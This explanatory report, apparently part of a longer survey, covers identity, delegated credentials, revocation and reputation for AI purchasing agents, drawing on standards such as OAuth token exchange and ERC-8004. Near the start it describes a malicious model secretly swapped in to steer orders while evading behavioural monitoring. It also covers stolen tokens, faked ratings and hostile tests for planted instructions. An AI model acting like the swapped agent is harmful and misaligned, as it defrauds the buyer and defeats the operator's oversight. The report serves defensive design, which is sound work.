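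An attacker could use the same gap deliberately. Ramil and colleagues describe someone who registers an agent, builds up a good reputation and then secretly replaces the model with a malicious one. Their answer, the ABCD framework, divides an agent's identity into four layers:

- **Algorithmic:** hashes of the model weights and any later fine-tuning, the version, and a snapshot of the configuration.
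- **Behavioural:** measurements over a period, such as response times and how often the agent refuses requests.
- **Cryptographic:** an identifier derived from a public key. The agent proves that the identifier is its own by signing a message that the other party has just chosen.
- **Delegation:** the identity of the human owner, the permissions granted and the dates between which they apply.

The behavioural layer is meant to expose a secret swap of the agent's model. In one example, an agent's record describes a model that responds in under 200 milliseconds, but measurements over 30 days show 220, so the system flags a mismatch. Ramil and colleagues note that a mismatch can also have innocent causes, including an overloaded computer and gradual drift in the model. Under stated assumptions, they prove theorems on detecting tampering, resisting impersonation and enforcing time limits on authority.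 They add that detection depends on how many measurements the system takes and how narrow the acceptable range is.

A replacement model could respond at the usual speed and refuse at the usual rate, but send slightly more orders to one supplier. Only a measurement of orders per supplier would reveal the change, and somebody would have to think of measuring that in advance. Narrower accepted ranges would catch more swaps but also raise more false alarms, each of which takes someone's time.

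The hash in an agent's record shows only which weights the agent is supposed to use. Ramil and colleagues present it as tying identity directly to the code, with no need to trust a third party, but their design leaves out special hardware that could prove which weights are actually running. A remote checker therefore has to infer this from the agent's behaviour. A company that rents its model usually can't compute the hash at all, because the developer keeps the weights private.

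Copying the purchasing software doesn't copy its identity, because the new copy lacks the secret key. If someone copies the whole machine, including the key, both copies can produce valid signatures and no cryptographic check can distinguish them. SPIRE's short-lived keys limit the damage only if the copy can't obtain new keys. The register may also help, since it can show two instances where the operator started one.

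An agent can also start helpers, called sub-agents. Suppose the purchasing agent starts three to compare chair prices. They may exist for only a minute, so no person could review an entry for each. But if they all use the purchasing agent's credential, any of them can place an order, and the records will attribute everything to the purchasing agent. Each should receive its own instance number, a link to PA-0417, and an end date no later than the task's. Bruno remains the accountable owner. The payment agent is a separate case because it works for many departments and has its own entry and owner.

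*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) lists identities centred on the agent itself and ways to distinguish AI from other workloads among the field's long-term questions.

### Binding an agent to a person

A signature can show that two messages came from the same agent without showing whom to contact about them. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024), an early paper on this problem, proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, an ID with attached information that others might need. A user could look up a safety certificate, and an investigator could find out whom to question after an incident.

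Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, argue that this and similar schemes make agents easier to find and check but don't tie their actions to a person who can bear responsibility. They compare making the agent itself responsible, which would require the law to treat it as a person, with binding every agent to a human or an organisation. They consider only the second workable at present, since AI systems have no legal standing of their own.

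The running example for the BAID design is similar to Alice's, with one agent buying a laptop from a merchant's agent. The buyer's agent first checks its user's biometric data, such as a face or fingerprint, so that only the owner can operate it. A blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, then records which user each agent belongs to. Before that record is made, an approved institution verifies the user's identity and issues a credential that can prove facts about the user without revealing their name.

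The third part is the most unusual. BAID uses the agent's program as its identity, in the way that a fingerprint identifies a person. The system computes a short cryptographic commitment *C* from the program, and changing the program changes *C*. The agent then runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a proof *π* that the program behind *C* turned a public input *x* into an output *y*. Any private inputs stay hidden. The other party computes

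Verify(*vk*, *C*, *x*, *y*, *π*) → accept or reject

where *vk* is a public verification key. An ordinary signature shows only that someone holds a key, whereas this proof also shows which program ran. The agent must present a separate signed credential that states what the user has allowed it to do.

Lin and colleagues built a prototype and report that checking a proof takes milliseconds and that the blockchain operations are economical. The agent also has to produce the proof, which in systems of this kind usually takes far more computation than checking it. A proof about the agent's own program would not cover a model that runs on someone else's servers, so a swap of that model could go unnoticed.

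When the purchasing systems team fixes a bug, the agent can keep its SPIFFE name, but under BAID the fix changes *C*, so the agent needs a new registration. BAID's approach is safer if the main worry is secret changes to the code, but the company would need another identifier to connect the old agent's spending with the new one's.

The biometric check probably suits a personal assistant better than a company's agent. The purchasing agent may place orders overnight while Alice is asleep.

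### Agents from outside the company

The furniture supplier that receives the order can't access the buyer's register or the server that signed the agent's identity document. Most guidance doesn't yet help much with this. *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary of NIST's project by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the project doesn't aim to identify or manage external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages may.

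| | The company's own agents | Strangers' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the register | The company | Someone else, or nobody |
| What the receiver can inspect | The running program and its machine | The message and its signatures |
| What it most needs to know | Which deployment and instance is acting | Which operator will answer for the agent |
| What it can do about a fault | Stop the agent | Refuse the request and contact the operator |

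Signed web requests partly establish which agent is acting. The operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at its own internet domain. The agent uses the secret key to sign chosen parts of each request, usually with a time limit, and the supplier's website fetches the public key to check the signature. The signature shows that the request came from someone who controls a key for that domain, which is much stronger evidence than the line of text in which a web program normally names itself. But a fraudster can buy a domain too, and the signature alone doesn't identify the business behind the domain.

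An organisational identifier can fill that gap. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a worldwide system of 20-character codes for companies and other organisations, which banks already use to identify the parties to financial transactions. The codes are public, so including one in a message does not prove who sent it. GLEIF has developed a signed version, the vLEI, in which a chain of signatures connects an organisation, and people with particular roles in it, to GLEIF. The buyer could use its vLEI to sign a statement that the purchasing agent's key belongs to the buyer. The supplier would then know which registered company to invoice or sue, although registration does not show that a company is honest or can pay.

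Ramil and colleagues prefer identifiers that agents generate from their own keys. They argue that a central registrar doesn't suit agents that people copy and retire quickly, across platforms that don't trust each other. This gives each agent a unique name, but one operator can create thousands of names with almost no effort, which also lets people inflate ratings. For the chair order, the supplier would still want a way to trace the agent to a company. The two methods can work together, with a new key for each instance and a signed link from each key to the organisation.

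### The privacy cost

An agent that is easier to trace can reveal more about the person it works for. Flanagan asks what an observer could learn from agents that look for housing, manage a medical condition or search for a new contract without the current client's knowledge. Websites already track people, but an agent's request may also include the person's purpose and constraints. An airline normally sees that someone looked at flights. It might learn from an agent's instructions that the traveller has a certain illness, is on a fixed budget and wants to keep a job interview secret from their employer.

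Flanagan is particularly concerned about identifiers that let different services connect one person's activities. She partly answers this objection by pointing out that software can be identified as an agent without identifying its user, and that a service can check an agent's authority without learning who granted it. For example, the supplier needs to know that the company will pay for the chairs, but not Alice's name or why she wants them.

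Ramil and colleagues let an agent show each party only a selected part of its identity, called a profile. An auditor might see the agent's identifier and owner, but not its model or performance. Lin and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs so that a user can prove, for instance, that they are over 18 without giving a date of birth.

Neither design fully meets Flanagan's concern. Every profile in the ABCD framework includes the agent's identifier, and in the worked example the same identifier appears in a financial market and a supply chain. If those two services shared their records, they could match them by identifier, whatever else the agent had withheld. BAID hides the user's legal identity but makes the link between user and agents publicly searchable on a ledger designed to be permanent. Anyone who discovered which entry was Alice's could find her other agents too.

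For most purchases, it is better to use a different identifier with each supplier and have the company's register hold the key that links them. OpenID Connect offers something similar for human logins. The furniture supplier and the stationery supplier would each recognise a returning customer, but they couldn't match their records by the agent's identifier. If an order went wrong, the supplier would give the company the identifier it has for the agent, and staff could trace the order to PA-0417, Alice and Bruno.

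This leaves the operator responsible for keeping the link between a person and their agent secret. That is reasonable when the operator is Alice's employer and the agent spends the employer's money. But a private individual who uses an agent to look for medical care has to trust the business that runs it not to leak or sell the link, and to disclose it after a genuine fraud.

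## Issuing, delegating and revoking an agent's credentials

The company can trace an order from PA-0417 to Alice and Bruno if PA-0417 really sent it. The ordering system relies on a credential to establish that. The common kinds of credential differ most in what happens when somebody steals one.

### Four kinds of credential

| Credential | What a thief could do with it | What the log would show |
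|---|---|---|
| Alice's password, shared with the agent | Anything Alice can do, until she changes it | "Alice", for her own orders, the agent's and the thief's |
| Static API key | Anything the key opens, until someone cancels it | The key, which several programs may share |
| Bearer token | Whatever the token allows, until it expires | The agent's usual name, perhaps with an unfamiliar network address |
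| Token bound to a secret key | Nothing, without the secret key as well | A refused request |

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post that warned companies against outdated security, lists password sharing first among bad practices. People already routinely give agents their personal and work passwords. This does the most damage where a company may later have to prove who made a transaction, as with payments and health records.

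An API key is a long string of characters that a service issues to a program. The company can cancel it without locking Alice out, which makes it better than a password. But a static key has no expiry date and usually gives access to everything the service offers. NIST notes that people often leave keys in configuration files and logs that many colleagues can read.

A bearer token works for whoever holds it, but it can expire after a few minutes and allow only certain actions. Tokens don't help much if each one still gives access to everything. They also don't help if a developer runs the agent under their own login, because the agent then has all of the developer's access and appears in the logs as the developer. If an agent asks a person to approve steps too often, NIST expects that person to start clicking "allow" without reading. Attackers already flood people with login prompts until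 they approve one.

The last row of the table describes DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which Fett, Campbell and colleagues define in *RFC 9449*. The agent creates a pair of keys, and the server that issues its token ties the token to the public key. With every request, the agent uses the private key to sign a short proof containing the request's method and web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The ordering system checks that the proof matches both the token and the request. A thief who finds the token in a log file can't produce the proof without the private key, and the company can tell from the failed attempt that the token has leaked.

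The proof doesn't include the contents of the request, so the agent's signature doesn't cover the €1,740. Only the encrypted connection protects that figure on its way to the ordering system. DPoP also doesn't stop malicious code inside the agent's own software, which can ask for signatures just as the agent does. Fett and colleagues, who discuss this for code in a web browser, see no likely defence at that level except keeping the code out. Such code could also sign proofs with future times and send them to the thief, unless the server requires each proof to include a random value that it has just chosen.

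### From Alice to the purchasing agent

OAuth lets Alice give the agent limited access without giving it her password. In the usual process:

1. The agent's software sends Alice's browser to the company's authorisation server, with a description of the access it wants.
2. Alice signs in there and approves the request.
3. The server returns a code that works once.
4. The agent swaps the code for an access token. It identifies itself with its own credential, such as its SPIFFE document, and proves that it is the program that started the process, so another program that intercepts the code can't use it.
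5. The agent attaches the token to each order, and the ordering system checks it.

A simplified token, with readable times in place of the usual numbers, might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "PA-0417" },
  "aud": ["ordering-system", "payment-agent"],
  "limits": {
    "actions": ["order", "pay"],
    "payee": "approved suppliers",
    "max_eur_each": 2000
  },
  "exp": "10:05"
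}
```

The subject, `sub`, is Alice, whose authority the agent is using. The actor, `act`, is the agent. The audience, `aud`, lists the systems that may accept the token. The staff directory isn't on the list, so it should refuse the token. The token expires at 10:05. The server signs the whole token and, if it uses DPoP, includes a fingerprint of the agent's public key. The token doesn't include the monthly limit because the amount left changes with every order, so the gate has to look that up.

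Without the `act` line, the token would still work, but the ordering system would treat the agent as Alice. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) calls this impersonation and uses "delegation" only for cases where the agent keeps its own identity. South's 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation described impersonation as common among agents, with logs that could not distinguish an agent's request from its user's. Adding the actor to the token is one of the easiest fixes, but the ordering system must also be set up to record it.

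The server may also issue a refresh token, which the agent uses to get new access tokens while Alice is away. The refresh token lasts much longer than an access token, so it needs better protection.

### Token exchange

The payment agent shouldn't use the purchasing agent's token to pay the supplier, because that token also allows orders. It needs a narrower one, and Jones and colleagues define a standard way to get it. The purchasing agent sends the payment agent the invoice and its token. The payment agent presents that token to the authorisation server as the "subject token", presents its own identity as the "actor token", and asks for a token that the payment service will accept. If the server agrees, it might issue this:

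```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "PA-0417" }
  },
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "limits": {
    "actions": ["pay"],
    "payee": "chair supplier",
    "max_eur_each": 1740
  },
  "exp": "10:03"
}
```

The outer actor is the agent now using the token, and the inner one is the agent that handed over the task. Each further handover adds another layer.

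The standard requires the payment service to decide whether to allow the payment using only the token's top-level contents and the current actor. Earlier actors, which appear in the inner layers, are "informational only". Suppose Bruno suspends PA-0417 at 10:02 because of a bad order. The payment service can see PA-0417 in the token but can't use the suspension as a reason to refuse the payment. Instead, the authorisation server must decline the exchange or withdraw the token it has issued.

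This rule is defensible because without it a payment service would need a policy on every agent that might appear further up the chain. But a company that follows the standard and wants to limit an agent to the authority shared by everyone in its chain, as proposed earlier, would have to work out that authority at the authorisation server before issuing the token.

Some protections in token exchange are optional. The first token can include a `may_act` entry that names the payment agent as an eligible actor, so the server can refuse any other agent. The server can also require whoever requests an exchange to identify itself. Without that requirement, a thief with one stolen token can exchange it for tokens that work elsewhere. The exchange leaves the first token valid and creates no lasting link between it and the new one, so cancelling the purchasing agent's token may not cancel the payment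 agent's.

Engineers have not yet agreed on how to use the nested chain. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that there are no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating it across several exchanges. They propose six versions, some of which disclose the whole chain and others only part of it. McGuinness (2026) adds in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that different kinds of token represent actors inconsistently and have no standard way to classify them, for instance as a person or an AI agent. No standards group has adopted either proposal.

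### Attenuation as a subset rule

Let *A*₀ be the set of all actions that Alice may take for the company, *A*₁ the set she passes to the purchasing agent, and *A*₂ the set that agent passes to the payment agent. Attenuation requires

*A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ ⊆ *A*₀

so that every action the payment agent may take is also one that the purchasing agent and Alice may take. The sets can be equal, although passing on everything is rarely wise.

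A handover can break this rule while appearing to narrow the authority:

| | Purchasing agent holds | Valid handover | Broken handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Approved suppliers | The chair supplier | Any account |
| Largest payment | €2,000 | €1,740 | €1,500 |
| Expiry | 10:05 | 10:03 | 10:05 |

The broken handover has the lowest payment limit of the three, but it allows a payment of €900 to an unknown account, which the purchasing agent could not have made. A server that compared only the amounts would approve the handover, so the server has to compare every term.

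The subset rule also has a gap where money is concerned. Suppose the purchasing agent has €2,000 for a task and gives each of three sub-agents authority to spend €2,000. Each grant is a subset of the original, yet together they allow €6,000. For a total budget *B* and grants *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, the company also needs

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B*

and something has to keep count. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system that reserves the amount against both the per-transaction and the total limit before it issues a credential, which then works once. It makes the reservation in a single indivisible step, so two requests that arrive together can't both claim the last €2,000.

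Token exchange doesn't by itself prevent a delegated token from carrying more permissions than the original. Under the standard, local policy determines what the authorisation server puts in the new token. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to the OpenID Connect login standard, would require checking the whole delegation chain and keeping each agent's permissions within those of whoever delegated to it.

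An alternative is to build the rule into the token, as macaroons do. The issuer has a secret key *K* and uses HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code that nobody can calculate without the key. It starts with

*t*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

and gives the holder the identifier and *t*₀. To add a restriction *c*₁, such as "pay only the chair supplier", the purchasing agent calculates

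*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, *c*₁)

and passes on the identifier, *c*₁ and *t*₁, but keeps *t*₀. The payment agent can add a second restriction in the same way. It can't remove the first, because that would require *t*₀, and nobody can work backwards from *t*₁ to find it. A service that knows *K* can recalculate the codes and check that every restriction holds.

The purchasing agent can do this without contacting a server, which makes delegation faster, but it can still choose the wrong restrictions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called CAPMAS that combines macaroons with a step that selects permissions according to the meaning of the task. According to the survey, this selection may depend on an AI model, and the cryptography only prevents later agents from widening the selected permissions. If the model gives a sub-agent access to every supplier when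 it needs only one, the macaroon will still grant access to all of them.

### Delegation signed by the user

In the examples so far, the authorisation server signs the tokens, so a supplier has to trust the server's record that Alice agreed. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that the user should sign the delegation herself. Their design has three tokens:

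- The user's ID token is the ordinary record of a login, signed by the identity provider.
- The agent-ID token describes the agent. It may contain only an identifier, or also the agent's capabilities, limitations and relationships to other AI systems.
- The delegation token contains the permissions, an expiry time or an address for checking whether the user has withdrawn them, and references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes. The user signs it.

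The hashes prevent someone from attaching Alice's permissions to a different agent. Information about an agent's limitations can matter too. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it a full patient record, including a specialist's video that the agent can't process, and the agent makes its diagnosis from the text alone. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have requested a human review.

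The main practical difficulty is probably protecting Alice's signing key. If it is stored on a computer that the purchasing agent controls, the agent could sign itself a larger grant. The company would need to keep the key on a separate device that shows Alice the terms before she signs.

She also has to understand those terms. South and colleagues suggest that users describe permissions in ordinary language, that an AI model translate the description into formal rules, and that users check the rules before they take effect. They leave testing how reliably models translate these descriptions to future work. They also argue that permissions should be built on limits on particular resources, such as files and accounts, because a conventional program can enforce those limits even when the agent has misunderstood its task.

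Payment companies have taken up signed delegation in a narrower form. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South describes, uses two signed records called mandates. An Intent Mandate records the user's instruction, for example to buy twelve office chairs for under €1,800, and a Cart Mandate records approval of a particular purchase. When the user has approved a task in advance, the agent may create the Cart Mandate itself, but only if the purchase meets the stated conditions exactly. *Provable Authority* mentions later work that adds a single-use rule to the protocol to stop anyone from replaying a mandate.

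### Longer chains

The OpenID Foundation paper found that OAuth suited an agent using several tools inside one company, with the user present. It found OAuth much less suitable for longer chains of agents, work that crosses company boundaries, and tasks that continue for hours after the user has left.

Shared agents are another gap. South found no widely used protocol for an agent that serves several people with different permissions. If Alice and an intern share the purchasing agent in a chat channel and the intern asks for a laptop, a token with Alice as its only subject doesn't show that the intern made the request. Even well-designed OAuth tokens don't help when an agent operates a web browser, because it clicks through a supplier's website as Alice would and never presents a token. The supplier's log then contains only Alice's name.

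*AI Identity* (2026) argues that no protocol can cryptographically prove which person authorised an action after three or four handovers, and that multi-agent systems will remain "fundamentally unaccountable" until one can. This seems too strong within a single company. If one authorisation server performs every exchange and keeps its records, staff can follow the chain from the payment back to Alice without any new cryptography. The argument is much more convincing between companies, because the supplier can't inspect the buyer's records and has little reason to accept the buyer's account of them in a dispute.

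According to *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026), by June the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, had approved a specification for carrying identity and authorisation from one organisation's systems into another's and was preparing it for publication. Both organisations would still have to agree in advance to trust each other's servers.

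### How far the standards have got

| Standard | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rich Authorization Requests | Detailed limits instead of broad labels | Finished; published by the IETF as RFC 9396 in 2023 |
| Transaction Tokens | Keeping the details of one transaction intact as it passes through a company's systems | Draft 11, July 2026; agreed by the working group and awaiting its final write-up |
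| WIMSE | Credentials that programs use with each other | Several drafts, at different stages |
| Model Context Protocol authorisation | Access to the tools that AI applications use | Rules of 28 July 2026 |

With Rich Authorization Requests, the purchasing agent could ask for "orders up to €2,000 from approved suppliers", whereas in an older OAuth request it might ask only for "purchasing". In a real token, this standard's `authorization_details` field could replace the `limits` field invented for the examples above. The standard provides the structure, but each service still has to define what its limits mean.

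*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a signed token that lasts for minutes at most and follows one request through a company's internal systems. The sample token, for buying 100 Microsoft shares, expires after six minutes. It fixes the action, the stock and the quantity, so a compromised program along the way can't change the order to 1,000 shares without invalidating the signature. The working group planned to send the draft for approval in December 2026.

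NIST presents Transaction Tokens as a way to help narrow authority along a chain of programs. In the current draft, however, each program must pass the token on unchanged, so most of the narrowing has to happen when the server creates it. The token is valid only inside one organisation's systems, and it doesn't prevent replay by itself. A program can refuse a transaction number it has already seen, but several copies of that program would need to share a list of the numbers they have seen. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), which was still an individual draft in May, proposes an extension for agents.

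Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) is an IETF working group. Slides from the IETF meeting in July list seven drafts, with the one on credentials in its last round of comments. Campbell, Salowey and colleagues hoped to finish that draft, *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026), before the November meeting, but it was still with the working group when they issued a new version on 30 October.

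According to notes from the same IETF meeting, Karthik Rampalli raised the problem of sub-agents that share their parent agent's credential, and proposed a signed record of each handover. Others asked how agents could share a credential that is bound to a secret key, and suggested that existing OAuth methods could prevent the sharing. Binding the credential to a key stops a sub-agent from using a copy of it, unless the parent also gives the sub-agent the key or signs its requests.

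The group also heard a proposal to use SPIFFE, WIMSE, OAuth and shared security alerts together for AI agents, without creating a new protocol. Most speakers supported it, though one objected that it confused the definitions of agent and workload. The chairs planned to ask soon whether the group should adopt it.

The Model Context Protocol connects AI applications to tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) made authorisation optional, so a tool server could follow the protocol without checking who was using it. The July rules (Model Context Protocol, 2026) say that authorisation servers must implement OAuth 2.1, a version of OAuth with stricter security requirements. These servers should also support client metadata documents, in which an application publishes its details at a web address for the server to read.

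An older method, in which applications register themselves automatically, is now optional. South had criticised it because anyone could create large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a responsible developer or company.

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that an MCP connection rarely involves only a user and one application, and may cross several systems and organisations. South noted that the rules in the 2025 version covered the connection between the AI application and the tool server, but not how that server logs in to the next system. If the payment agent reaches the bank through a tool server that holds a static API key, the bank sees only the key, not the chain of delegation from Alice to the payment agent.

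### The cost of a stolen token

Suppose a thief steals a bearer token as soon as the server issues it and places a €2,000 order at once, then another every two minutes. If the token lasts *L* minutes and the orders are *g* minutes apart, the thief can place

*N* = ⌈*L* / *g*⌉

orders, where the brackets mean rounding up. A 60-minute token allows 30 orders, worth €60,000. A 5-minute token allows three, at zero, two and four minutes, worth €6,000. These figures assume that no gate limit stops the orders first.

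Software can work much faster than that. At one order a second, the 5-minute token would allow 300 orders, worth €600,000. South therefore considers expiry times a poor fit for fast agents and recommends also limiting how many times a credential can be used. A token valid for one order would cap the loss at €2,000 however fast the agent works, as long as all the systems that accept it share a record of its use.

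Short token lifetimes have drawbacks. An agent whose tokens last five minutes has to renew them at least twelve times an hour, and it stops within five minutes if the authorisation server fails. Short lifetimes also give little protection against a thief who has a usable refresh token or controls the agent's machine, because the thief can keep getting new tokens.

Delegation can also extend access beyond a token's short lifetime. If the server gives each exchanged token a fresh five minutes, a chain of three tokens can last almost fifteen minutes after the first is issued. Jones and colleagues don't require the new token to expire with the old one, and Tulshibagwale and colleagues explicitly allow a transaction token to outlive the token exchanged for it. The company can prevent this by applying attenuation to time as well, so that no token expires later than the one it came from.

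### Timing a revocation

Revocation withdraws access before it would have expired. As in the case of Alice's resignation, a service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will accept a revoked token until it expires. Macaroons are even harder to revoke, because agents can pass on restricted copies that the issuer never sees. Every copy contains the original identifier, so services could refuse the original and all its copies. But each service would need an up-to-date list of revoked identifiers, which would give up some of the advantage of working without a server.

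South calls revocation largely unsolved for such chains, but points to some useful parts. The Shared Signals Framework lets an identity provider alert other systems almost immediately when access changes. Another protocol lets the provider order a particular service to end a user's access. A company can find out how well its own arrangements work by running a drill:

1. List every credential the agent holds or has passed on, including refresh tokens, exchanged tokens, sub-agents' tokens and keys in scripts.
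2. Start the purchasing agent, three sub-agents and the payment agent on a harmless task, such as ordering from a test supplier.
3. Have each of them, and a separate program with a copy of the token, send a small request every five seconds.
4. Withdraw the purchasing agent's access at a recorded time, *t*₀, in the way staff would during a real incident.
5. For each credential *i*, record the time *t*ᵢ of the last request that any system accepted.
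6. Try to renew, exchange and delegate again, and restart the agent to see whether it gets a new credential.

The result is the slowest time, max(*t*ᵢ − *t*₀), since a thief needs only one credential that still works. For an invented company with 5-minute tokens, the drill might produce this:

| Credential | Last accepted request after withdrawal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh token | None accepted | The authorisation server checked its own records |
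| Purchasing agent's token, and the copy | 4 min 10 s | The ordering system checked only the signature and expiry |
| Sub-agents' tokens | 4 min 10 s | They were using the purchasing agent's token |
| Payment agent's token | 7 min 40 s | The server had given it a fresh ten minutes |
| API key in an old script | Still working after an hour | Nobody had included it in the withdrawal procedure |

Each delay needs a different fix. The ordering system could check each token with the server before accepting a large order, and the server could make exchanged tokens stop working no later than the original. Each sub-agent needs its own token so that staff can stop one without stopping all three. The company should cancel the script's key and search for similar keys.

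South distinguishes revoking an agent's current access from removing its identity and all its permissions, because an agent that stays registered may be able to regain access. If PA-0417 is still active in the register, SPIRE may issue the restarted copy a new identity document within seconds, and the agent can go back to buying chairs.

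## Using reputation and certification to decide how far to trust an agent

A valid credential shows which agent sent a message and what authority it has, but not whether the agent does its job well or its operator keeps promises. Suppose the finance department wants to let Alice's purchasing agent buy from sellers outside the approved list. The agent finds twelve chairs for €1,500 through a selling agent that the company has never dealt with. The seller is a registered business with a genuine credential, but it might take the money and send nothing. Knowing the seller's past conduct would help the company decide how much to risk.

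The company needs reputation less when judging its own agents, because staff can test them and read their logs. Reputation matters most in what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls open environments, where agents from different organisations meet and no central authority governs them.

### Instance, product or operator

Ratings attached to a running instance are lost when it restarts. Ratings of a product build up quickly because every company using the software contributes to them, and they help find defects. But one seller may set up the software sensibly while another tells it to take payment for chairs that are out of stock. The second seller, as the operator, chose those instructions and can refund the buyer.

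Failure to deliver should therefore count against the operator, whichever of its agents took the order. Technical mistakes, such as wrong quantities, should count against the deployment that made them and the version it was running. A buyer needs to see both records, since a large operator's thousands of good orders could hide one bad agent.

### What 300 clean orders show

Suppose the selling agent has completed 98 transactions properly and failed in two. The plain average is 98%. A more cautious estimate starts from a uniform prior, which treats every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any evidence arrives. After *g* good and *b* bad transactions, the estimated reliability is

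(*g* + 1) / (*g* + *b* + 2)

which here gives 99/102, or about 97%. The correction is small after 100 transactions but large after one. A single good transaction gives a plain average of 100% and an estimate of only 2/3.

A spotless record can be used to estimate how unreliable an agent could still be. If each transaction fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of 300 clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.01, so a failure rate of up to about 1% is compatible with the record at 95% confidence. This estimate may be too low if the transactions are not independent. For example, if one customer placed all 300 orders for the same item, the orders may all have failed to reveal the same fault.

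Now suppose those orders were all for €50 and the company is considering one for €2,000. It has no past large orders from this seller to count as good or bad, so the formula applied to large orders alone returns its starting assumption of 1/2.

A larger order also gives the seller more reason to cheat. Cheating on a €2,000 order brings in forty times as much as cheating on a €50 one and does about the same damage to the seller's record. If the seller earns €5 on each small order, it makes €1,500 from 300 of them, less than it could steal from one large buyer. Weighting the record by order value would make the problem worse, because the small orders total €15,000 and would count for more than seven successful large ones.

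The company could instead raise the limit gradually by allowing orders up to twice the size of the largest one the seller has delivered. If the limit started at €50, the seller would have to deliver six orders, the last for €1,600, before it could receive one for €2,000. This slows a fraudster down, but one who builds up trust with forty companies at once could still cheat them all on the same day.

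### A shared registry

Few buyers have made 300 transactions with the same agent, so they may want to pool their experience. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes doing this on the Ethereum blockchain, with stronger checks for riskier tasks. The standard has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services, the reputation registry stores feedback, and the validation registry is meant for independent checks, such as rerunning a job.

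Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, anyone can rate an agent except its owner and the owner's authorised operators. A rating consists of a number, optional labels and an optional link to evidence. The rater pays a small network fee, and nobody checks whether the rater ever used the agent. An earlier draft required the agent to sign a permission before a client could rate it. The designers acknowledged that fake raters could still get through, and the deployed version dropped the requirement.

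Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and no working validation registry.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid file and at least one listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
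| Raters flagged as part of a coordinated group | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing a score above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged raters whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. A shared source is suggestive but not conclusive, because one business can legitimately fund many customers' accounts. The other weaknesses don't depend on this method. The registry calculates a plain average and accepts almost any number, so a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce the score of the most-rated agent, which has 1,552 ratings, from 99.9 to zero.

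Capping ratings at 100 would stop that attack but not a slower one. To raise an average from *m* to *τ* when an agent has *n* ratings, an attacker needs

*k* = ⌈*n*(*τ* − *m*) / (100 − *τ*)⌉

ratings of 100. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten more to reach 90, but the median agent in the study needed only one. The numbers don't even measure the same thing. Some raters use a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, and a few hundred entries record revenue in dollars.

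The registry has grown since May, but about 92% of its rated agents still had exactly one rater in early December, according to live counts from ASPERN, a site that tracks agents' activity on blockchains. By the same counts, ten addresses wrote 34% of the 911,582 ratings.

The designers left scoring to outside services and warned against averaging everyone's ratings, but Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to judge the raters did not yet exist. The researchers recommend using medians, capping each rater's influence and requiring evidence of a real transaction. Proof of payment is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fraudster can pay themselves from a second account for little more than the network fee.

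### A certificate

Certification relies on one organisation's tests instead of many strangers' opinions. In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched a certification scheme for AI agents called AIUC-1. Its requirements cover security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. The agent's supplier pays for the assessment.

*What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the scheme's first accredited auditor, describes a certification process that usually takes four to eight weeks. The supplier chooses which agent to submit, then AIUC looks for gaps in the agent's safeguards and helps to close them. Next, AIUC runs hostile tests to see whether the agent leaks data, invents facts, follows planted instructions or uses its tools unsafely. Finally, the auditor reviews the evidence. Sensiba, another auditing firm, says this evidence includes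 production code, configuration and logs, and that the tests involve thousands of hostile prompts.

These tests provide evidence that a registry's ratings usually lack, but the earlier arithmetic doesn't apply to them as directly. If an agent passed 3,000 tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, assuming real attacks resembled a random sample of the tests. But attackers look for whatever the tests missed, so the real rate could be higher. For the chair order, a certificate would also be better evidence that the selling agent resists manipulation than that the seller delivers chairs.

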